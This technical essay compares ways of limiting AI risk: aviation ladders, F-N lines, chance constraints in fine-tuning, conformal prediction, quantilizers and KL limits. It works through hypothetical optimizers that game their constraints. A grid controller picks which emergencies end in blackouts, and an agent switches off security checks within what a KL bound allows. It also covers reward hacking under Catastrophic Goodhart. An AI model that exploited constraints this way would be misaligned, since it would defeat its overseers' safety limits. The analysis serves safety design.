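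Each number applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour as a total divided among failure conditions. The aim is for all systems together to cause less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have a total of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Nobody has a complete list of failure conditions for an AI agent with access to many tools.

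The most severe class has no upper limit, so a failure that kills two people and one that kills 500 have the same permitted probability. On an aircraft, the number of seats largely limits how many people a failure can kill. The legal definitions of AI catastrophe also have no upper limit, but nothing similar limits the harm an AI failure can cause.

### A ladder for the power grid

Suppose the grid's regulator limits the daily probability of any blackout to 10⁻², of a blackout that costs 100 or more to 10⁻³, and of one that costs 1,000 or more to 10⁻⁵. The controller uses the whole 10⁻⁵ on regional emergencies, where it gains most. Blackouts in gas shortages cost 500 each, so they can take up the other 0.00099 of the 10⁻³ limit. The remaining 0.009 of the 10⁻² limit goes to heat waves, which leaves nothing for busy afternoons.

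Expected gain = 0.00001 × 50 + 0.00099 × 20 + 0.009 × 5 ≈ 0.065

Expected loss = 0.00001 × 10,000 + 0.00099 × 500 + 0.009 × 20 ≈ 0.78

Under the 1% limit alone, the figures were 0.35 and 52.5. The ladder therefore costs the controller about $285,000 a day and saves everyone else about $51.7 million.

The next table adds two other rules, a limit of 0.775 on the expected loss and a cap of 77.5 on expected shortfall at the 1% level. Both are set to match what the ladder achieves, and neither is combined with a separate limit on the probability of a blackout.

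| Rule | Probability of a blackout | Expected gain per day | Expected loss per day | Average loss per blackout | Share of emergencies with a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at most 1% | 1% | 0.35 | 52.5 | 5,250 | All |
| Ladder | 1% | 0.065 | 0.78 | 78 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected loss at most 0.775 | 5.1% | 0.110 | 0.78 | 15 | None |
| Expected shortfall at most 77.5 | 5.1% | 0.114 | 0.88 | 17 | None |

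For the same expected loss, the controller gains more under the expected-loss limit than under the ladder, but the limit permits five times as many blackouts. The controller lets the power fail on every busy afternoon and in every heat wave, because these blackouts gain the most per dollar of damage. Expected shortfall permits slightly more damage because the busy afternoons fall outside the worst 1% of days. If the regulator adds a 1% limit on blackouts to the expected-loss limit, the controller keeps the power on in every emergency and its gain falls to 0.068, still slightly more than under the ladder.

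Within each step, the ladder works like an ordinary probability bound, so the controller still fails in the cases where it gains most from failing. The top step also doesn't limit how severe a failure can be. If an emergency blackout caused a loss of 10 million instead of 10,000, the controller would follow the same plan under the ladder, and the expected loss would rise from 0.78 to about 101. Under the expected-loss limit, the change would make no difference, because the controller already avoids those blackouts.

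### Frequency–fatality lines

Regulators can replace the steps with a continuous line. Let F(n) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. A frequency–fatality line requires

F(n) ≤ k / nᵇ for every n

The right-hand side is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and b sets how steeply it falls. The societal risk curves that Dalrymple and colleagues mention for AI have this form.

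Each value of n gives one chance constraint, whose harm event is "n or more deaths". (For rare accidents, the yearly frequency is almost the same as the probability of an accident in a year.) Together, the constraints require the system's losses to have first-order stochastic dominance over the reference distribution described by the line. This means that, for every x, a loss of x or more is no more probable for the system than for the reference. The average of any penalty that grows with the loss is therefore no higher for the system than for the reference.

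An F-N line limits the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths to k/n^b. Systems that only just meet the same line can have very different expected deaths. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 1. A system that just touches the line and whose accidents are all the same size has 0.01 expected deaths a year. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares it with a system that touches the line at every n up to 1,000, which has 0.075, or 7.5 times as many. That factor would be about 23 if the line continued to 8 billion deaths, and infinite if it had no upper end. A steeper line with b = 2 limits expected deaths to 1.65 × k a year, even if severity has no ceiling.

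Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. The conclusions can be unreasonable because the verdict depends only on the point where F(n) is largest relative to the line, as in Høj's comparison. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, show the inconsistency with two systems and the line 1/n. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each, so both are exactly at the limit. If the criterion were consistent, the pair would also be exactly at the limit when a regulator assesses them together against a doubled line, 2/n. But together they have 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, and the doubled line permits 0.2, so the pair uses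 only 55% of its allowance.

If both accident frequencies were 50% higher, each system would exceed its own line by 50%, but together they would use 82.5% of the doubled allowance and pass. A company with two AI products that each fail such a test could therefore gain by submitting them as one system.

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule to minimize expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents when larger accidents may carry extra weight. A limit on expected disutility adds up properly: two systems that are exactly at their limits are exactly at the combined limit. It also implies a line. If u(L) is the disutility of a loss and its average is at most ε, then

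P(L ≥ x) ≤ ε / u(x) for every x

So a regulator who limits the average of n² also imposes a line with b = 2. The reverse isn't true, because a system that touches this line at every n has an infinite average of n².

### Whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

The steepness of a line reflects whether one accident with 100 deaths is considered worse than 100 accidents with one death each. When b is 1, the larger accident has to be 100 times rarer than the smaller one, so the expected deaths are equal. When b is 2, it has to be 10,000 times rarer.

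Høj shows that a line with steepness b corresponds to a disutility of nᵇ for an accident with n deaths. If one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, 100 separate deaths count as 700 million. With b = 2, a single accident with 100 deaths counts as 70 billion. With b = 3, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as about 7,000 trillion, far more than the world's yearly output, which Høj puts below 100 trillion. Høj recommends that analysts estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents and count them as losses, instead of leaving them implicit in the slope of a line.

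There is also an argument for accepting some risk of large accidents. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proves that anyone who prefers to share risks equally must be risk-prone about the number of deaths, meaning that they prefer a gamble to a certain number of deaths equal to the gamble's average. Suppose one person faces a 2% risk of death and another faces none, so there is no chance that both die. If each faces an independent 1% risk instead, expected deaths are the same, but both die with probability 0.01%. The probability that nobody dies also rises slightly, from 98% to 98.01%. Preferring the equal split therefore means accepting a chance that both die, which someone who wants to avoid catastrophes would rule out by leaving the whole risk with one person.

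Evidence on people's preferences is mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* asked people to make a related choice between the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people and an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. A majority showed an aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equity. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies from psychology, economics and decision science and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

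Keeney's result also assumes that individual risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and works out when more equity and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic. If a lottery picks exactly one of 100 people to die, everyone has the same 1% risk and two deaths are impossible, so equity doesn't conflict with avoiding catastrophe. If an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person again has a 1% risk, but the situation is as catastrophic as it could be. Equity therefore doesn't determine how steep a limit on AI catastrophes should be.

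A regulator can reject catastrophe aversion and still have strong reasons to set a very low limit on the probability of the largest disasters. Unlike many small disasters, a global one may leave no hospitals, governments or other people to help the survivors, and human extinction would also prevent every later life. These are further losses, so they belong in L whatever the shape of the penalty.

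### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Language-model researchers have begun to write limits on the tail of harm into training. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often this happens. They start with 5,000 prompts, each with a safe reply. The degradation Δ of an example is the fall in the log-probability that the model assigns to the safe reply, compared with a reference model from before the fine-tuning. Their rule is

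P(Δ > τ) ≤ α

They prefer this to a limit on average degradation because the average can be acceptable even when degradation is large on a small share of prompts. But taken literally, their rule with α = 5% doesn't restrict how far 250 of the 5,000 examples degrade.

In practice, the method does restrict this, because of a technical change. Training follows gradients, and a count of violations has no useful gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a ramp that rises with the degradation:

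average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α

The ramp is at least 1 for every violation, so a model that meets this condition also meets the original rule. Dividing both sides by β gives

average of (Δ − τ + 1/β)₊ ≤ α/β

This is an integrated chance constraint with threshold c = τ − 1/β. Since the excess over τ is never larger than the excess over c, the average excess over τ is also at most α/β. In the main experiments, τ is 0.1, β is 10 and α is 0.05, so c is zero and the average degradation, counting improvements as zero, can't exceed 0.005.

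A single safe reply could still lose 5,000 × 0.005 = 25 units of log-probability if no other example degraded, which would make it about 70 billion times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential version of the ramp, which puts far more weight on large degradations. With the same settings, it would stop any example from degrading by more than about 0.65. But even the unchanged reference model would break the limit at those settings, so a developer would have to choose different settings.

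To test the method, they fine-tuned three models on sentiment, news-topic and mathematics tasks, and made half of the 1,000 training examples harmful exchanges. A classifier then judged the models' replies to 700 new harmful prompts. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 4B:

| | Harmful replies, sentiment task | Accuracy, sentiment task | Harmful replies, mathematics task | Accuracy, mathematics task |
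|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 35% | 94% | 35% | 17% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55% | 97% | 64% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with the constraint | 34% | 96% | 36% | 27% |

The constraint kept harmful replies at about the level of the reference model, but it reduced performance slightly in the sentiment task and greatly in mathematics. Because it limits only the change from the reference model, it does nothing to remove the 35% of harmful replies that were already there. With SafeLoRA, a competing defense, the larger Qwen model produced fewer harmful replies in all three tasks than it did with the constraint, but learned less mathematics.

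The evidence on the tail is weaker. On the sentiment task, the 99th percentile of the classifier's harm score fell from 0.99 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.95 with the constraint. But the score measures how confident the classifier is that a reply is harmful, not how much damage the reply could do. Raising α, the permitted fraction of violations, from 1% to 20% hardly changed the results, which suggests that α didn't determine them. Training also estimates the constraint from only ten safety examples at each step, and Entesari and Fazlyab note that sampling noise can lead to violations.

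### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build stochastic dominance into training. A cost model scores how harmful each reply is, and Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, so Q(0.99) is the cost that only the worst 1% of replies exceed. They train the new model to be as helpful as possible while requiring

∫₀¹ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

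The integral adds up the improvements over the reference model and counts any deterioration as zero, so it can miss a large increase in the cost of the worst replies. Suppose every reply from the reference model has a cost of 20, while the new model's replies have a cost of 5 in 99% of cases and 10,000 in the other 1%. The improvements add up to 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, which meets the threshold of κ = 10 that Chittepu and colleagues use, yet the average cost has risen from 20 to about 105.

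The constraint also gives training little reason to repair such a tail. Where the new model is already worse than the reference, making it slightly better or worse doesn't change the integral. (The smoothing that Chittepu and colleagues apply softens this.) A rule that enforced dominance would limit the deteriorations instead:

∫₀¹ (Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q))₊ dq ≤ ε

With ε = 0, the new model would have to be at least as good at every quantile. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees the full improvement in a risk measure only if the deteriorations vanish, which they expect will typically happen as training converges.

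They also propose giving more weight to the worst quantiles. This makes it harder for improvements in ordinary replies to mask a bad tail, but improvements in one part of the tail can still mask deterioration in another. If all the weight is on the worst 5% of replies, large enough improvements in four of those five percentage points can offset any deterioration in the remaining one.

The experiments compared small Qwen models trained with seven weightings against Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits only the average cost. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's replies as safe, compared with 97% for the version that weighted the worst tail, 92% for the version with equal weights, and 88% for one that concentrated on a single quantile. The tail-weighted version reduced the cost of the worst replies compared with Safe RLHF but had a higher average cost. Five of the seven versions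 did better than Safe RLHF on their own weighted measure and two did slightly worse, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

These comparisons report only improvements minus deteriorations, so they don't show whether any part of the tail got worse. The tail-weighted version is meant to control the worst cases, but it had only a small advantage over Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Another language model judged it less harmful on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest.

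### Severity-weighted limits on hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model, and some are much more dangerous than others. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) first treats them all alike. For each question, the method samples answers one at a time and checks them automatically. It stops once the checks establish with 95% confidence that the probability of an invalid answer is above or below a limit ε. If the probability is below the limit, the user gets the next answer. Otherwise, the system declines to answer.

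Mohandas then proposes a version that accounts for severity. Each kind of violation has a weight, the cost C of an answer is the sum of the weights of its violations, and the rule becomes

P(C > τ) ≤ ε

A wrong date might have a weight of 1 and a wrong drug dose a weight of 100. With τ = 10, the limit would apply only to answers with a weight above 10, such as the wrong dose. But this is still a chance constraint, only with a higher threshold, so answers with weights of 11 and a million count equally. Mohandas also suggests a hierarchy in which the system must certify the most important constraints, such as safety, before it considers the others. With a separate limit for each threshold, this would become a ladder like the one in aviation.

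The experiments test only the yes-or-no version, with ε = 0.4. The method accepted answers to all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, such as questions about future events. Every accepted answer was valid. Easy questions needed 9.3 samples on average, but the paper's formula requires at least 17 valid answers in a row, so the reported results don't fully match the stated guarantee.

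A limit of 40% is far too loose for severe harms, and tighter limits quickly become impractical to certify. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires about 32,000 valid answers to a single question, and a limit of 10⁻⁵ requires about 36 billion.

### Severity scales and rare losses

All of these rules require some scale of severity. A ladder only requires failures to be ranked, so the FAA has to decide whether a failure is major or hazardous, but not how many injuries are as bad as one death. Expected loss, expected shortfall and expected disutility require the severity of every harm to be measured on a single numerical scale.

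Machine-learned scores don't supply these amounts. Chittepu and colleagues' cost model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of replies, so its scores reflect how consistently people would call one reply more harmful than another. People might agree almost unanimously that an insult is worse than a polite refusal, and that instructions for a nerve agent are worse than an insult. The two gaps in score could then be similar, even though the difference in possible damage is far larger in the second comparison.

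Applying these rules also requires credible estimates of losses that almost never occur. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, supporting a limit of 10⁻⁵ per trial takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without one. An expected-loss limit is even harder to support because the tester must also know the largest possible loss.

The FAA doesn't accept an aircraft design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, so engineers usually calculate the probability that several parts fail together. If two parts fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁵, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA warns that calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain, and it asks engineers to consider causes that could disable several parts at once. Such shared causes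 are a more serious concern for AI systems. When one copy of a model checks another, a developer can't simply multiply their failure rates, because the copies share their training and probably many of their mistakes.

The FAA doesn't apply probability limits where it can't define the scenarios well enough to estimate a probability. For example, it exempts failures of escape slides and emergency lighting because so many factors can lead to an aircraft evacuation, and it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI developer can do something similar by limiting what a system can damage, as the prepaid card did for the shopping agent.

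## Rules that limit the choice of failing scenarios

Limits on severity make the worst failures rarer, but an optimizer can still choose which scenarios fail. Other rules restrict that choice, either by setting a separate limit for each kind of scenario or by keeping the optimizer's policy close to one that people already trust.

### A limit within each scenario

Instead of P(H) ≤ δ, a regulator can require

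P(H | s) ≤ δ for every scenario s on a list

If the grid controller may allow a blackout on at most 1% of the days of each kind, it can no longer allow one in every regional emergency. Its expected loss falls from 52.5 a day under the overall 1% limit to 0.53, and its expected gain falls from 0.35 to 0.0044.

Part of that drop occurs because the new rule also makes blackouts less likely overall. Only 6% of days are strained, so the rule cuts the total probability of a blackout to 0.06%. A fairer comparison is with an overall limit of 0.06%, under which the controller would black out 12% of emergencies and nothing else, for an expected loss of 6 and a gain of 0.03. At the same probability of harm, the limit within each scenario reduces the expected loss by a factor of 11.

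The rule doesn't make individual failures milder. The average blackout still costs 880, as it did when blackouts were spread over all strained days, whereas the graded allowances cut the average to 78.

The result also depends on how the regulator divides the scenarios. Suppose that 1% of regional emergencies come with a winter storm, when a blackout causes a loss of 109,000 instead of 9,000, so the average over all emergencies is still 10,000. If the controller also gains more from a blackout during a storm, it will use its whole 1% allowance for blackouts during storms and keep the power on in every other emergency. The expected loss then rises from 0.53 to about 5.5, although the controller still complies with the rule. If a controller can distinguish cases that the regulator's list groups together, it can always choose which of them fail. A list with a single entry, "strained days", would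 permit exactly what the overall limit of 0.06% permits.

### Evidence from conformal prediction

Statisticians have measured how errors are distributed under the average guarantee of a method called conformal prediction. A conformal classifier gives a list of possible answers rather than one, and guarantees that the right answer is on the list with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual procedure is to take examples that the classifier wasn't trained on, find the cutoff at which 90% of the right answers would make the list, and apply that cutoff to new cases. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, as long as new cases come from the same source as the examples.

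Here the harm event is a list that omits the right answer, and allowing some omissions makes the lists shorter. Suppose that half of all photographs show a plant that anyone could name, and the other half show one of five look-alikes, each equally likely. The lists are allowed to omit the right answer in up to 10% of cases. The lists with the shortest average length then have one name for each easy photograph and four for each hard one. All the omissions fall on the hard half, where the right answer is missing 20% of the time.

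Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove the general result with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies the cutoff rule. Leaving a label off a list shortens it by one and uses up error allowance equal to the label's probability, so the best procedure drops every label whose probability is below a single threshold. In one of their examples, 95% of cases belong to a common class and 5% to a rare class that partly overlaps it. If the lists must be right 95% of the time overall, the formulas imply that they include the common class in about 99% of the cases where it is correct, but the rare class in only 24%. About three quarters of all errors then fall on the rare class, which is the wrong place to allow them if the rare class is melanoma and the common one is a harmless mole.

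A single threshold doesn't always produce this imbalance. Sadinle and colleagues also sorted abalones, a kind of sea snail, into three age groups of broadly similar size. They chose one threshold so that 90% of the lists overall would include the correct age group, and the rate within each group was 89% to 92%. Setting a separate limit for each group hardly changed the length of the lists.

In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) looked for hard cases rather than rare ones. They searched for the slice of the data, at least a tenth of all cases, where the lists had the lowest success rate, then measured that rate on fresh cases from the slice. With 500 training examples of protein measurements from mice, the single-threshold method was right 90% to 91% of the time overall but only 80% to 83% in the worst slice, depending on the classifier. Their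 own method adds labels from the most probable downward until the total probability is high enough, so hard cases get longer lists. One version of it was right 90% to 91% of the time even in the worst slice. Its successful lists were slightly longer, with 1.04 to 1.36 labels on average, compared with 1.00 to 1.22 for the single-threshold method. The single-threshold method did better on images of handwritten digits, where it was right about 87% of the time in the worst slice with 10,000 training examples.

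These improvements have been measured but not proven, because the new method's formal guarantee still covers only the average. *Set-valued classification*, a 2021 overview, treats the two kinds of limit as separate problems and measures both the error and the length of the lists either on average or at each point. Some researchers deliberately vary the permitted error. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets it according to the difficulty of each case and keeps only the average guarantee.

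A guarantee for each class can require far longer lists of candidate answers. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tested lists of plant species on a collection of photographs with 1,081 species, most of them rare, with the permitted error set at 10%.

| Method | Average names per list | Species that the lists miss at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
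| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate guarantee for each species | 780 | 0 |

A list of 780 names is too long to be useful. The lists are this long because a separate 90% guarantee for a species needs at least nine calibration photographs of it, and a species with fewer has to go on every list. The method in the middle row gives up the guarantee for each species but still more than halves the number of badly served species. Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to 33 threatened species. The lists then included those species more often and became slightly longer, with no visible effect on the other species.

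The shortage of data would be worse for AI safety, where the scenarios that matter most are rare. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, showing that the probability of a blackout during a regional emergency is at most 1% requires 299 emergencies without a blackout. Emergencies occur on one day in 200, so collecting that many would take about 164 years. A developer can simulate emergencies instead, but the guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

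### What data alone can't guarantee

Without assumptions about the data, we can't avoid the problem of drawing up a list by guaranteeing every case individually. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Their example is a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for their blood pressure after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. Each patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like them.

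Earlier theorems, restated by Barber and colleagues, show that if patients' features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. No two patients are then exactly alike, so the data can never rule out that a given patient responds differently from all similar patients. For lists of labels, the equivalent is a list of every label. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions similar results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

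Barber and colleagues then weaken the demand. They ask for an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share k of the population. There is a crude way to achieve this, which is to hold the overall error rate to α · k. Even if every error falls in one group of size k, the error rate there is at most

(α · k) / k = α

With α = 5% and k = 10%, the overall error rate has to be 0.5%. Their main theorem shows that no method that has to work for all groups and all data can give meaningfully shorter ranges on average. On the power grid, the crude method would hold the total probability of a blackout to 0.005%, which guarantees that at most 1% of emergencies end in one. The controller's gain would be 0.0025, compared with 0.0044 under the limit within each scenario.

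The theorem does not apply to a list of groups fixed in advance. It also does not apply to some larger families of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient, as long as the family is simple enough for the amount of data. The other way to avoid the theorem is to assume something about the world, as Bengio and colleagues did for their 2024 guardrail.

### Limits recomputed as events unfold

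In a task with many steps, what counts as a scenario changes as the system learns where it is. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, plan for cases like an underwater vehicle that explores the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. They use a quantity called execution risk, the probability of a future failure given everything that has happened so far. If the next action fails immediately with probability r, then

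execution risk now = r + Σ P(next state) · (execution risk there)

where the sum runs over the safe next states.

Suppose the vehicle has a 10% chance of finding a valuable site beside a cliff. If it finds the site, it will approach and accept a 10% risk of destruction. It takes no other risks. Its execution risk at launch is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the plan meets a 1% limit that applies only at launch. At the cliff, its execution risk is 10%, so the plan would fail if engineers recomputed the risk along the way and applied the same limit. Choosing between these two limits extends the hospital's choice between a bound on the average and a bound on each day to a sequence of decisions.

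Recomputing the risk must not renew the allowance. A vehicle that makes a new plan every day for 100 days, with a new 1% allowance that it uses in full each time, has a 63% chance of being destroyed. If it instead starts with a single allowance of δ and its first step uses r, the formula leaves an average of (δ − r) / (1 − r) for the states it may reach next. When δ is 1% and r is 0.4%, that average is about 0.6%. A limit that applies only at launch lets the planner divide this remainder unevenly among those states, and under the cutoff rule it goes to the states where taking risk brings the most benefit.

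Ayton and Williams check each possible history separately. For a history without a failure, they calculate the probability F that at least one of its actions would have failed, and require the odds, F / (1 − F), to stay within the limit. The approach to the cliff has odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%, so a 1% limit rules it out. They designed the check to make planning faster, since a computer can test one history without knowing the rest of the plan. Their lemmas also imply that, with a constant limit, the execution risk never exceeds the limit after any safe history. The check rejects some plans that would have met the limit at launch, and on problems small enough to solve exactly, the loss of reward averaged on the order of a few percent.

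Ayton and Williams also propose limits that aren't constant. A risk-bounding function sets the permitted probability of failure according to the expected reward, because mission designers will accept more danger for a more valuable mission. With the function 0.004 × reward, a mission worth 1 may fail with probability 0.4%, and a mission worth 10 with probability 4%. This is reasonable for an uncrewed vehicle, where the worst outcome is losing the vehicle and the owner bears the loss. For the power grid, it would loosen the limit where risking a blackout gains the most, which is also where blackouts do the most damage. The function doesn't depend on severity, since Ayton and Williams treat every failure as equally disastrous.

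### Three limits on departure from a trusted policy

All the rules so far require someone to say what counts as harm. An alternative is to start from a policy with an acceptable record, such as the habits of experienced human operators, and limit how far the AI may depart from it. How well this works depends on how departure is measured.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's computers, and the trusted policy is what its human administrators would do:

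| Action | Probability under the trusted policy | Gain to the agent's objective | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 90% | 1 | $0 |
| Major upgrade | 10% | 5 | $100 |
| Switching off all security checks | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The administrators' expected loss is $11, of which $10 comes from upgrades and $1 from the remote chance that one of them switches off the checks.

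**Acting differently with probability at most δ.** The agent copies the administrators except on a fraction δ of occasions, when it can do anything. This raises the probability of harm by at most δ. With δ = 1%, the agent switches off the security checks 1% of the time, and the expected loss is about $10 million. Like a bound on the probability of harm, the rule doesn't limit how severe the harm is or which cases fail.

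**Capping the growth of each action's probability.** Let π₀(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted policy and π(a) its probability under the agent's. The rule is

π(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q for every action a

With q = 10%, no action may become more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that follows this kind of cap, called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by their gain, takes them from the top until their total probability under the trusted policy reaches q, and picks at random among those in proportion to their trusted probabilities. No other agent under the cap has a higher expected gain, because moving probability from any of these actions to a lower-ranked one can't raise the expected gain.

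The cap limits expected loss for any loss that is never negative. Multiply both sides of the rule by L(a), the expected loss from action a, and add up over all actions:

Σ π(a) · L(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · L(a)

So the agent's expected loss is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The proof doesn't depend on the choice of L, so the designers don't need to know the losses or have thought of every kind of harm. If the loss is 1 when the damage is at least x and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of damage of at least x, so that probability also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, for every x. If the cap applies to the agent's choice in each situation, the same argument works within each situation, including ones that nobody listed. For example, if human grid operators had blackouts on 0.1% of days of each kind, a cap of ten would limit the controller to blackouts on at most 1%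 of days of each kind, as the limit within each scenario did.

In the computer example, the agent with q = 10% makes major upgrades nearly every time and switches off the security checks once in 100 million. Its expected loss is $110, exactly ten times the administrators'.

**Limiting KL divergence.** Developers who train language models with human feedback usually keep the new model near the old one with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

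KL = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become. Because of the logarithm, a huge increase in the probability of one action can add little to the divergence. For example, raising the chance of switching off the checks from one in a billion to 1% adds only 0.15 nats.

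The quantilizer's KL divergence from the administrators is ln(10), or 2.3 nats. The next table compares the other rules with one that only limits the agent's divergence from the administrators to 2.3 nats. In each case the agent gains as much as the rule allows.

| Rule | How often it switches off the checks | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1 in a billion | 1.4 | $11 |
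| Acts differently at most 1% of the time | 1% | 11.4 | $10 million |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 nats | 13% | 131 | $130 million |
| No action more than ten times as likely | 1 in 100 million | 5 | $110 |

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit can fail however strict it is. The theorem applies when the reward under the trusted policy has a finite mean and a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large rewards falls more slowly than any exponential decay. A policy can then have an average reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the trusted policy is as close to zero as one likes.

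The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. It scales all those rewards' probabilities up by the same factor, and scales the rest down evenly. The average reward rises by at least about c, because the construction moves a probability of about c/t to rewards of at least t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1 / P(reward > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises.

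Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x², for x of 1 or more, so the average reward is 2. If t is one million and c is 100, the policy raises the probability of a reward above one million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. The average reward rises to about 202, with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. If t is one billion, the average is the same, but the divergence falls to about 0.0000024 nats. If the probability of a reward above x were e⁻ˣ instead, raising the average by 100 would require a divergence of at least 95 nats.

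Kwa and colleagues apply this to a reward that is the sum of true value and error. If the error has a heavy tail and true value doesn't, a policy can earn an enormous reward from errors alone, while its true value is no better than the original model's. They call this outcome "catastrophic", meaning only that the optimization achieves nothing. But the proof works for any quantity with a heavy tail, including losses. If the losses from rare failures under the trusted policy are heavy-tailed, some policies are almost identical to it by KL divergence but have an expected loss a thousand or a million times as high. Capping each action's probability at ten times its probability under the trusted policy would limit the increase to a factor of ten.

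Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards have heavy tails, using two open models that score text for use in training. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters and the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, so they had light tails. The smaller model's scores also had light tails, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

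Random samples are a poor guide to extreme values, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model. The chat model was so unlikely to write that text that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and would raise the average score by only 0.026. On this evidence, the construction wasn't a practical threat to these models. However, the evidence covers only small reward models, and the search reached a tiny part of the possible texts. Training that rewards an agent for real outcomes may be different, since some outcomes, such as financial returns, are known to have heavy tails.

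Even where rewards have heavy tails, training may not find the policies in the proof, because other policies also score well. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward would rule out the proof's policies. But they warn that a trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Bounding the reward would therefore make the agent indifferent to severity, like a trader with limited liability.

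### What the cap costs

Of the three limits, only a cap on each action's probability controls expected loss whatever the losses are, and it does so by restricting good actions as much as bad ones. If human chemists would find a certain drug once in a million attempts, an agent with a cap of 1,000 can find it at most once in 1,000. The same cap lets the agent make any of their mistakes up to 1,000 times as often. The cap most restricts the things people wouldn't have done themselves, which are largely what they want capable AI for.

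The bound also depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If the administrators switched off the security checks once in 100,000 occasions rather than once in a billion, their expected loss would be about $10,000, and a cap of ten would permit an expected loss of about $100,000. In practice the trusted policy may be a model trained to imitate people. Such a model could be more likely than those people to take rare harmful actions, and sampling would be unlikely to reveal the difference. If the trusted policy's losses have an infinite mean, as in the Pareto example with an exponent of 1, a cap of ten puts no limit on the expected loss.

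Finally, the cap has to cover a whole course of action. An agent that may double the probability of each of its decisions can make a particular sequence of 20 decisions about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. A designer who wants to cap the whole sequence at a factor of ten can allow each decision a factor of only about 1.12, and the agent then does almost exactly what the administrators would have done.
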